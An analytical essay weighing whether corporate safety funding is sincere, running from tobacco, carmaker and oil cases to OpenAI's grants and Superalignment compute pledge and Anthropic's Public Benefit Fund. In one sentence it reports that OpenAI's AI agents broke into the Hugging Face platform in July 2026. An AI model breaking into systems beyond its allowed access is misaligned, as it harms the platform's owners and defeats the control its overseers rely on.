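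The Six Cities study later tested those rules. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking, body weight, exposure at work and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%), as *Particulate Matter Air Pollution* reports. That study and a much larger American Cancer Society study of more than 550,000 adults greatly influenced the 1997 American limits on fine particles. Industry critics wanted the underlying data and suspected that something other than pollution explained the deaths.

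The institute commissioned a new team to reanalyse both studies and published the results in 2000. For Six Cities, the team reproduced the original finding almost exactly, with a death rate 28% higher in the most polluted city. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* describes how the team also tested whether education, income, poverty or unemployment could explain the pattern in the Cancer Society data. These differences between cities did not account for the pattern.

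Later follow-ups of the same six cities found similar results. *Long-term air pollution exposure and cardio-respiratory mortality* compares three analyses, with follow-up ending in 1989, 1998 and 2009, which found that deaths increased by 13%, 16% and 14% for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. The carmakers had helped to pay for a check that could have undermined an expensive regulation but instead strengthened the case for it.

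This is strong evidence that the institute was independent, but much weaker evidence that the carmakers were sincere. They had a selfish reason to accept strict rules, because regulators would have ignored research from a body that the industry controlled. Outside the institute, the carmakers' lobby group used other research to cast doubt on the link between air pollution and disease while Scott Pruitt headed the EPA, according to a news summary, the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Science*.

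### What four oil companies said, promised and spent

Oil companies' spending on clean energy is a different kind of case, because most of it is investment in their own businesses, not research grants to others. It is useful here because *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) separately measured the companies' words, promises and money from 2009 to 2020.

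The researchers measured what the companies said by counting how often 39 keywords appeared in their annual reports, adjusted for the length of each report. They measured promises and deeds with 25 yes-or-no indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for concrete actions. For each indicator, a company scored +1 in a year when it met it, −1 when it did the opposite and 0 when there was no evidence either way. To track the money, the researchers examined capital spending, earnings, production, reserves and sales.

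BP's annual reports used terms about the energy transition 50 times in 2009 and 418 times in 2020. Pledges also increased, especially at BP and Shell after 2016, but in most years all four companies scored much lower on actions than on pledges. ExxonMobil and Chevron never scored above zero on actions during the period. BP promised in its 2019 annual report to shift investment away from oil and gas, but in the same year it gained access to another 58,000 square kilometres for exploration.

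Between 2010 and late 2018, clean energy made up a little over 2% of capital spending at BP, 1.33% at Shell, and less than 0.25% at each of the American companies. ExxonMobil spent an estimated $318 billion buying back its own shares between 2002 and 2021, and about $10 billion on what it calls lower-emission energy, according to *The influence of share buybacks on ill-health and health inequity*.

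Missing figures made it hard to check whether Shell kept its promise to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020. Shell published the amount only for 2020, when it invested $0.9 billion. That was a tenth below the minimum it had pledged, in a pandemic year. Li and colleagues call it less than half of what Shell pledged, which is true only of the $2 billion maximum. The missing figures for 2018 and 2019 are arguably a bigger problem than the 2020 shortfall.

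Li and colleagues conclude that accusations of greenwashing are well founded. Their data support the accusations against companies that claimed to be transforming their whole business. The study doesn't establish motive, though, and some of its measures are rough. ExxonMobil mostly published short summary reports, which distorts its keyword counts, and carbon capture makes up much of the "clean" spending at Shell and Chevron.

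BP and Shell talked more about the transition than the two American companies did, and they also spent more on it and took more action. Their words exaggerated what they were doing, but an observer who ranked the two European companies above the American ones on words alone would have been right.

### How the cases compare

The scores in the table reflect what outsiders could see at the time. Timing for the oil companies is unclear because their pledges grew over several years, while climate policy tightened in Europe and weakened in the United States.

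| Case and period scored | Size | Delivery | Timing | Recipients' freedom | Funder's own products | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research council, 1954 to the 1980s | Unclear | Good | Bad | Good | Good in the announcement, bad in the projects | Companies used it to spread doubt; lawyers ran part of it |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, 2017 to 2019 | Bad | Too early | Bad | Bad | Mixed | Industry-friendly research; funder left early |
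| Health Effects Institute, to 1986 | Bad | Good so far | Bad | Good | Good | Confirmed findings that hurt its industry funders |
| Four oil companies, 2009 to 2020 | Bad | Bad where checkable | Unclear | Doesn't apply | Mostly bad | Li and colleagues found words far ahead of actions; motives unproven |

Outsiders could judge timing earliest, often on the day of the announcement, but it looked suspicious for all three research bodies, including the one that turned out well. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, meaning it barely helped distinguish sincere funding from insincere. Size was no more useful for these bodies, since the Health Effects Institute had a small budget and a larger one wouldn't have made the tobacco council honest. Size was more informative for the oil companies, because they claimed to be changing their whole business, and the share of their spending that went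 to the change is a direct test of that claim.

Delivery was the most misleading signal. The cigarette makers needed a working research council to point to whenever a new study came out, so they had a reason to keep paying for as long as the controversy lasted. Full payment therefore does more to rule out a company that wants a headline than one that wants long-term cover.

Recipients' freedom was also a misleading signal for observers who judged it by asking recipients. Judging it by the funding rules worked better. Both the tobacco council and the Health Effects Institute had scientists on their committees, so an observer can learn very little from the presence of a scientific advisory board. But the institute also had a second funder with opposing interests, a board that the industry couldn't pick alone, and a duty to publish everything. These facts were public in the 1980s. Some restrictions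 are harder to see because they are in private agreements, such as Coca-Cola's research contracts.

An observer could tell the tobacco council from the institute by whether the research examined the funder's own product, but only by looking at individual projects. "Tobacco and health" and "the health effects of emissions" sound equally promising, so the observer had to check whether the studies could produce findings that hurt the companies.

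None of the five signals would have revealed the lawyers' special projects, which came out because courts forced the companies to hand over documents. The carmakers' lobbying suggests that a company can also fund one admirable institute and get more convenient research elsewhere, so a good score for the institute doesn't show that the rest of the company's spending is sincere.

Outsiders can partly get around this problem by comparing results across funders. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites an analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Of the studies without financial conflicts of interest, 95.1% found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. The gap is far too wide to be chance, and finding it didn't require leaked documents. It could come from slanted methods or from a choice of gentler questions, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.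 The comparison also requires years of published studies.

### What four cases can support

Four cases can't show how often each signal is right. If the two tobacco bodies were a random draw from all insincere funders, and both appeared under pressure, the true share of insincere funders that appear under pressure could be as low as 22% at the 95% confidence level. At that share, two in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Estimating a likelihood ratio would also require the share among sincere funders. The only candidate here is the Health Effects Institute, and its funders' motives are uncertain.

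The cases weren't chosen at random either. The tobacco council is well known because litigation exposed it, and the institute because its rules worked. The sample leaves out companies that misled the public but were never sued, and honest programmes that nobody wrote about. If the insincere funders who get caught are the clumsy ones, signals that fit the known scandals will work less well on careful companies.

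Hindsight affects the scores too. A reader in 1955 might reasonably have thought that research into other causes of cancer was good science, but knowing how the tobacco story ended can lead us to mark the council down for choosing those projects. A fairer test would give people documents from the time, with names removed, and ask them to score the funding before learning the outcome.

A few cases can still disprove a general rule. The tobacco council shows that a company can keep paying scientists for decades, and let many of them publish freely, without being sincere. The Six Cities reanalysis shows that industry money doesn't always produce the result the industry wants.

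## How large is the funding beside what companies spend on capabilities?

AI developers promise something vaguer than the oil companies did, so it is less obvious what share of their spending an outsider should expect to go to defence. The basic ratio is simple:

size ratio = AI defence funding ÷ capability spending in the same period

But a critic and a press officer can get wildly different answers from it without either of them using a false number.

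### One grant programme, seven denominators

Zaremba said the OpenAI Foundation was finalising about $130 million in AI resilience grants. OpenAI's own costs in 2025 were far larger, according to audited accounts first reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and verified by the Financial Times. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) lists the main items as $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for "cost of revenue", which for an AI company is largely the cost of running its models for customers. OpenAI's plans for future computing are much larger still, at about $600 billion through 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that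 an investor presentation had raised that total to $856 billion by July 2026.

| Denominator | Amount | $130 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | 1.0% |
| Research and development, 2025 | $19.18 billion | 0.68% |
| Research and development plus cost of revenue, 2025 | $26.68 billion | 0.49% |
| All costs, 2025 | $34 billion | 0.38% |
| Planned computing, average year to 2030 | about $100 billion | 0.13% |
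| The foundation's assets, end of 2025 | $167 billion | 0.08% |
| Planned computing, July 2026 total | $856 billion | 0.015% |

The top figure is about 65 times the bottom one. The third row comes closest to capability spending, so about 0.5% is the fairest single answer. Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to its priorities, and total costs include advertising and office rent.

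Planned computing spending is the worst basis for comparison because it covers many years, while the grants are a single round, and because the plans keep changing. OpenAI cut its figure from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion earlier in 2026, before the July presentation raised it again. Relative to those plans, a grant programme of constant size would have more than doubled and then shrunk by 30%.

Cash burn, which news reports often use, is also a flawed measure because it is what a company spends minus what it takes in, so it falls when sales rise. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) gives the projection for 2026. The July presentation raised projected computing costs but lowered projected burn, so comparing defence funding with burn would have made OpenAI look more generous even as its computing budget grew.

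The 0.5% is a rough figure because it compares 2026 grants with 2025 costs, and OpenAI's costs are rising fast. The company spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, well under half the 2025 figure. If capability spending grew by 50% in 2026, the ratio would be about 0.3%. If the grants also run for three years, a single year's share would be nearer 0.1%. However, the $130 million leaves out OpenAI's own safety staff and whatever the company funds directly, so the ratio covers only one programme.

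As of January 2026 the foundation shared all but one board member with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so comparing its grants with the company's spending is reasonable. But when the foundation sells shares to pay for a grant, the company's budget for chips stays the same. The grant leaves less money for the foundation's other causes, such as curing diseases, not for OpenAI's next model, though OpenAI gets some of the credit.

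### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

Critics of the foundation usually compare its grants with its assets. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, roughly 0.02% of the $167 billion it held at the end of the year. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a large Californian grant-maker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources.

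The comparison is a bit unfair for 2025, because the foundation received its stake only when OpenAI restructured at the end of October. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot's extract from The New York Times. It gave away nearly three times that amount during the year.

In another respect the comparison is too kind. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes where nearly all the money went: technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans, AI literacy and similar work. These may be good causes, but they aren't AI defence. For the purposes of the size ratio, the foundation's numerator for 2025 is close to zero, and the denominator hardly matters. (OpenAI also started a $2 million programme for research on AI harms late that year, which some critics called "grantwashing".)

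In 2026, the foundation approved about $1 billion in grants over eight months, equal to 0.6% of its year-end assets. Again, only part of this is for defence. Claw Times, a small news site, reported that the foundation's plan to give at least $1 billion within a year covered life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. If Zaremba's $130 million all falls within the approved $1 billion, AI resilience gets about an eighth of the total.

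The foundation's assets are hard to value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides them into $140.2 billion of shares in OpenAI's business and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. No stock exchange lists these shares, so their value is based on what investors paid in private funding rounds. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the stake at about $130 billion, without the extra rights, and *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* (2026) used $180 billion. Depending on the figure used, $1 billion is between 0.56% and 0.77% of the foundation's wealth. That range is tolerable, but there is more uncertainty about how much the foundation could raise if it tried to sell a large block of shares quickly, which no valuation shows.

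One benchmark for this ratio is the US rule that private foundations, the tax category that includes most large grant-makers, must generally pay out 5% of their assets a year. On $167 billion, that would be $8.35 billion. The rule doesn't bind the OpenAI Foundation, which despite its name is a public charity, a category with no minimum payout. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring, which some commentators suspected had turned it into a private foundation.

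The foundation is therefore breaking no rule by giving less than 5%, and it has a practical excuse because its wealth is mostly on paper. That excuse is limited, because Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation also draws its wealth from companies it controls, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that it makes large, predictable grants every year. Its companies are profitable, though, whereas OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025.

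### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's spending, against which its defence funding can be compared, became much easier to find in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion.

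Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, gives 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion and computing costs of 160% of revenue, or about $7.3 billion. The percentages need some care, because Huxiu gives 48% for the first half of 2026 but the dollar amounts give 55%. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, supports the 2025 figure. It used press reports to put Anthropic's computing costs at $6.8 billion, made up of $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers.

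Estimates of Anthropic's future commitments vary as much as those of OpenAI's. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Huxiu counted more than $530 billion for computing services and leases together, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. A critic could make Anthropic's defence funding look smaller by comparing it with the highest estimate.

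Safety funding is the harder side of this comparison to measure. One outside award with a published amount is the $10 million for Canadian AI research announced on Anthropic (2026)'s website. It would equal 0.11% of the computing bill for the first half of 2026 if all of it went to safety, and 0% if none did. Neither percentage is a good measure of Anthropic's safety spending, because the company does a lot of its safety research in-house. EconoTimes reports the computing bill to the nearest million dollars but gives no figure for that research. The shares pledged by the founders and employees don't fill this gap yet.

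Anthropic would have needed about $44 million of defence funding in those six months to match the 0.49% from the OpenAI table. This comparison slightly favours Anthropic, because its computing bill excludes researchers' salaries, while OpenAI's research costs include them. The measure also favours companies that spend less on training. The Next Web put Anthropic's training spending in spring 2026 at roughly a quarter of OpenAI's, so Anthropic could then have matched OpenAI's share of training costs by giving about a quarter as much.

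Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, it may reflect the filing's audience more than the budget. A company gains by making its safety spending look large to legislators, but investors may prefer it to look small. A large safety budget would therefore be better evidence of sincerity in a share prospectus than in a blog post, because it could put off some prospective investors.

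Even this comparison isn't possible for Google DeepMind and Meta. Both are part of businesses that earn most of their money from advertising, and spending on data centres there supports search, video or social networks as well as AI. A safety grant would look tiny beside Google's total investment and generous beside DeepMind's payroll. A missing ratio is a reason to ask for figures, but counting it against companies would penalise them for having other businesses.

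### What are credits worth?

Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional sincere developer, announces a $50 million programme to protect hospitals from hackers, made up of $10 million in cash and $40 million in credits at list price. Each dollar of credits used costs Larkfield 60 cents to serve, and half the credits expire unused. Larkfield spends $5 billion on capabilities that year.

| How to count the credits | Credits | Credits plus cash | Share of capability spending |
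|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $40 million | $50 million | 1.0% |
| Cost of serving all of them | $24 million | $34 million | 0.68% |
| Cost of serving those used | $12 million | $22 million | 0.44% |
| Leave them out | $0 | $10 million | 0.2% |

The 60 cents is close to real figures. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving models to earn $4.5 billion in 2025, or 60 cents per dollar, and OpenAI's accounts give 57 cents. These are averages over what customers actually paid, so if big customers get discounts, a dollar's worth of usage at list price costs less to serve.

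The averages can overstate or understate the cost of free requests. On idle chips, an extra request costs little more than the electricity. When demand exceeds a company's computing capacity, every free request displaces a paid one, so the true cost is the lost sale and list price may be about right. The fair method depends on how busy the data centres are, which outsiders rarely know.

The credits' value to a hospital is separate from their cost to Larkfield. A hospital that receives $1 million in credits but would have paid only $200,000 for the same service is better off by $200,000. The cost matters for judging Larkfield's sincerity and the value for judging whether the programme does any good, but a headline figure in list prices gives neither.

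Counting in-kind support at face value can affect the ratio more than everything else combined. OpenAI's $1 billion cyberdefence promise is all in kind, and counting it at face value in a single year would raise the ratio from 0.49% to about 4.2%. Wording such as "up to" inflates totals further. In December 2026 an EconoTimes headline gave "up to $25 million" as the credits that came with the launch of an OpenAI cybersecurity model on Amazon's cloud service. That figure is a maximum, and the developer pays only for the credits customers use.

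### Safety research that improves the product

In-house research is probably the largest part of many developers' safety effort, and outsiders disagree about what belongs in it. Suppose Larkfield also spends $60 million on testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen, and $170 million on training them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It gives $20 million in outside research grants. If we leave out the hospital programme, the grants alone are 0.4% of Larkfield's $5 billion. Adding the tests brings the ratio to 1.6%, and adding the training as well brings it to 5%.

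If the aim is to detect sincerity, the numerator should leave out most of the spending on training models to refuse requests such as a poisoner's. There is a case for the broadest version, because this training makes models safer and someone has to pay for it. But Larkfield's insincere rival, Dunmore, would pay for most of it too. The dangerous-ability tests should partly count, because Dunmore might run only the few that reassure large customers.

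It seems better to publish a narrow ratio and a broad one, with a list of what each includes, than to split each project into a safety share and a product share. The split sounds more precise, but it would come from the company, which has an interest in the answer. With two ratios, a company that moves its instruction-following team into the "safety" column raises only the broad one.

A company's stated purpose can't settle which spending counts as safety either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI. Someone who took that literally could count the entire budget as safety spending, because all of it goes to developing AI in a way the company considers responsible, but the resulting ratio of 100% would be useless for comparing safety spending with capabilities spending.

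### Independent funders as a yardstick

Grants from a funder that sells no AI give some idea of what defence work costs and what people with no product to promote think is worth funding. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

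The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million is more than three and a half times as large as the Redwood grant, but both are tiny beside OpenAI's capability spending. The whole Redwood grant equals 0.13% of what OpenAI spent on research and on running its models in 2025, or about half a day's spending. An amount that small relative to a developer's spending can still support an organisation able to investigate that developer.

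Independent funders may become less independent of the AI industry. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That is a projection, and only part of the money would go to AI defence. But Stan makes a fair point that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend partly on those companies' share prices.

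### How large would be serious?

In 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with many colleagues, called on large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For OpenAI in 2025, a third would have been $6.4 billion. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. Both targets cover work inside the company, so neither is a standard for grants. A company could also reach a third largely by relabelling existing work as "safety and ethical use", which costs much less than new research.

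Signalling theory suggests a different threshold. Funding is strong evidence of sincerity only if it exceeds what looking sincere is worth to the company. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to The Next Web. If looking responsible added 0.1% to that, it would be worth $852 million, and a company that cared only about its value would readily pay $130 million for it. If it added 1%, the threshold would be about $8.5 billion, close to what the foundation would have to pay out if the 5% payout rule applied to it. Nobody has measured the real percentage, but any plausible value puts the threshold far above the present resilience grants. Their size is therefore almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

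A small ratio is weak evidence of insincerity, since a sincere funder might have one too. The usual explanation is a shortage of good projects. A third of OpenAI's 2025 research budget would pay for more than 170 grants the size of Redwood's, and there probably aren't enough experienced people to staff even a quarter of the organisations receiving them. A funder that spent the money anyway would pay for bad research and might bid up salaries for the good researchers.

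A shortage of good projects is a decent excuse for limited funding of research on controlling AI, which depends on scarce specialists. It is a weaker excuse for protective masks, air cleaning in hospitals or repairs to old software, where funders can spend large sums on work that needs fairly ordinary skills. Funders are also partly responsible for the shortage, because few people leave a well-paid job to start a testing laboratory when nobody has promised to pay for its third year. A funder that really lacks projects can pay for training, offer longer grants and publish how many good applications it turned down for lack of money. A high number would mean that it did have projects to fund.

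Growth over time is better evidence than one year's ratio. OpenAI's nonprofit made $7.5 million in grants in 2024, or 0.06% of OpenAI's total costs that year. The share rose to 0.12% in 2025. The $1 billion approved in 2026 would be 2.9% of the 2025 costs, though it covers all causes and the 2026 costs will be higher. The defence grants of a funder that started with few staff and applicants should show a similar rise. If they stay flat for several years while capability spending keeps doubling, a shortage of projects will be a much less convincing explanation for the low funding.

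## Did the promised money and computing power arrive?

A growing grants budget is evidence of sincerity only if the money reaches recipients, and the record is mixed. The OpenAI Foundation awarded all $50 million it had promised to community groups. But OpenAI gave its best-known safety team a small fraction of the computing power it had promised, according to people who worked on or close to the project. Most of the larger pledges are too recent or too vague to judge yet.

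### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led it. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) opens by promising the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", where "compute" means computing power. Further down, it repeats the promise but adds "over the next four years".

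The extra words could describe when researchers would use the chips or when OpenAI would acquire them. The South China Morning Post took the four years as the period for acquiring them, while The Decoder, a technology news site, described the pledge as a fifth of "today's secured computing power". OpenAI was buying computing power quickly, so a fifth of everything it secured by 2027 would have been a much bigger promise than a fifth of what it had in July 2023. It was also unclear which teams would receive the computing power. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, and it could later have counted their work towards the 20%.

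People who agreed that the promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could still disagree about how quickly the team would receive its share. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the figure. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented number), "20% each year" would give the team 20,000 chips for four years, and "5% a year" would give it 5,000. The source also mentioned a version in which the team got 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth, which would mean 1,000 or 2,000 chips until July 2026 and then about 15,000.

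Kahn, an editor at Fortune, spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. All said it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and its requests for extra chips between reviews were routinely refused. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded it the same month, less than a year after the announcement, and moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

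The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff forced Altman's return. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If the five are right, the promise may have been sincere but broken because of the boardroom fight, though that excuse is much weaker if the shortage existed from the start. All the sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares, so readers can't weigh their individual grievances.

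Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in The New Yorker in April 2026, in a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, Murati reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

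The 1–2% isn't directly comparable with the 20%, because it is a share of the company's growing compute, while the promise apparently covered only the compute OpenAI had on one date. If OpenAI's compute had tripled since then, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one, which would satisfy "5% a year", at least for as long as the team existed. If the promise was instead to provide most of the chips in the fourth year, OpenAI has until July 2027 and has not yet broken it.

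These readings are too generous. A company that planned to deliver late would presumably have told the team so, and it probably wouldn't have closed the team in the first year. Murati's reported answer also makes little sense if most of the chips were still to come. Nor can the company claim, as funders often do, that it couldn't find enough good projects, because the team asked for more and the company refused.

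OpenAI's motives are less certain. Demand for ChatGPT made chips scarce, and executives may have made the promise sincerely but been unwilling to give up the chips months later. But OpenAI had already benefited from the promise. Leike told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool", which means that researchers stayed at the company partly because of chips that mostly never came.

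### The OpenAI Foundation's record

The foundation's promises are in dollars, which are easier to count. The table keeps pledges apart from commitments (approved awards to named recipients).

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First community fund | $50 million | Pledge |
| October 2025 | Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledge |
| December 2025 | First community fund, 208 groups | $40.5 million | Commitment |
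| March 2026 | Four programme areas, within a year | At least $1 billion | Pledge |
| April 2026 | Life sciences | $100 million | Grants announced |
| By June 2026 | First community fund, second wave | $9.5 million | Commitment |
| After April 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million | Grants being finalised |
| September 2026 | Public health data | More than $125 million | Grants announced, some recipients named |
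| October 2026 | Second community fund, 163 groups | $50 million | Commitment |

The community funds have the cleanest record, though they don't fund AI defence. The two waves of the first fund add up to exactly $50 million, and the foundation had plenty of candidates, since nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the open call. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation named the second wave's recipients and promised another $50 million for 2026. By October it had chosen recipients for all of that money. Outsiders can check whether grants arrived by asking recipients such as Dollar For, a nonprofit that helps patients get hospital bills forgiven.

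The health grants are also fairly easy to follow. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names several recipients and describes what each will do. For example, OpenADMET will build open datasets on how the body absorbs drugs, and the University of North Carolina will collect data for personalised cancer vaccines. In a few years, sceptics can check whether these datasets exist.

AI resilience is the programme that matters most here, and its announcement gave outsiders the least to check. Zaremba reported more than $130 million in grants but didn't name any recipients or give individual amounts, promising that the details would follow soon. The foundation was still finalising the grants, so the money was somewhere between a pledge and a commitment. Readers couldn't tell how many laboratories would receive money, or how it would be divided between work such as air cleaning and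 testing AI models.

The foundation appears to have done better with the $1 billion it promised in March 2026. The grant approvals reported later that year reached that total in about eight months, well before the deadline, though the foundation had paid out only several hundred million dollars. Taylor wrote that the foundation expected to "invest" the money, which could mean either approving grants or paying them. If it means approving them, the foundation has kept its promise early.

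Outsiders still can't see clearly where that billion went. The 2026 programme grants in the table total about $405 million, including the resilience grants that were not yet final but excluding the last $9.5 million of the 2025 fund. Nearly $600 million of the approvals must therefore be in other awards, perhaps partly in the foundation's separate programme on jobs and the economy. The reported payment total covers all the programmes, so it could include a lot of resilience money or hardly any.

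The $25 billion pledge is much harder to judge, because the foundation set no deadline. Zaremba says only that it expects to invest the money "in the years ahead". At $1 billion a year this would take 25 years, and that is optimistic because the current $1 billion also covers jobs and community groups. The health and resilience grants in the table total $355 million, and at that amount a year the pledge would take about 70 years. The foundation is new to grant-making, though, so it would be unfair to hold it to its first year's pace.

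The foundation hasn't said how it will divide the $25 billion between disease and resilience either. It could spend $24.9 billion on medicine and $100 million on resilience and still keep its promise. In that case, the $130 million would already be more than enough. For defence against AI risks, the $25 billion is therefore a pledge of an unknown amount, even though the foundation's assets could, on paper, cover all of it several times over.

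Better figures should appear in the foundation's annual tax return, where US charities list their larger domestic grants. Charities can file as late as November of the following year, so the public may have to wait until late 2027 to check what the foundation paid in 2026.

### How binding is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund?

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it was committing 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

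Perhaps none of this will be AI defence funding. Anthropic says it does its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. For the fund, it suggests large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. The fund is still a useful test of how firmly a company can bind itself, because each of its conditions gives the company a different way to avoid the commitment.

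The stockholders' approval was still outstanding on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public a month later, which changed who could give that approval. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. If the fund goes to such a vote, the founders can approve it alone. The need for approval is therefore a small obstacle if the founders want the fund, and it would be a poor excuse if the shares were never transferred.

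The further 2% instalments are weaker promises because the board can decide against them. They are also ambiguous, because each step could mean a rise of 50% of the baseline or a rise of 50% over the previous step. If the company's value rises to four times the baseline, the first reading gives six steps, and the fund could grow from 5% to 17% of the shares. The second gives only three complete steps, and the fund could reach 11%.

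The baseline matters just as much, and Anthropic had not disclosed it when it announced the fund. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares sold at $83 and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. If the baseline were the $83 price, the first extra 2% would become possible at $124.50, assuming the number of shares stayed the same. If the baseline came from an earlier, lower-priced funding round, Anthropic could already have passed that step. Anthropic also expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would add to its value, so a baseline set before the sales would be easier to pass than one set after them.

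The board's discretion is a little more reassuring at Anthropic than it would be at most companies. Zinner explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the general vote that elects the other three. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Directors elected by such trustees have less reason to save the shares for investors, but nothing obliges them to hand the shares over.

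The fund's legal form matters most because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, as a limited liability company, and so still controls any shares the fund holds. If Larkfield gave 5% of its shares to an independent charity, it could not take them back, and the charity could sell them the next day to pay for hospital air filters. If Larkfield instead moved them to its own subsidiary, nobody outside the company would gain anything until the subsidiary gave something away. Anthropic's 5% therefore remains a pledge after the transfer, until the fund approves an award.

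Anthropic chose this form because it lets the fund switch between kinds of giving. That is a reasonable motive, since a charity would find it harder to send money directly to people such as laid-off call-centre workers. But the form also makes the fund harder to monitor, because limited liability companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations do, according to an Associated Press report cited by EconoTimes. EconoTimes also cites the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, who warned that payments outside conventional charity could be harder to assess. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, and it promised to publish the fund's governance and valuation milestones in the coming months. As of 21 October, it had not named any overseers or recipients, or set out a payment schedule.

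Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That total includes the company's 5%, the founders' personal pledges, and shares that employees have pledged and Anthropic matches. About half of the employees take part. These promises come from different people and bind them to different degrees, so the 20% total can't be marked "delivered" or "broken" on any one day.

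### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

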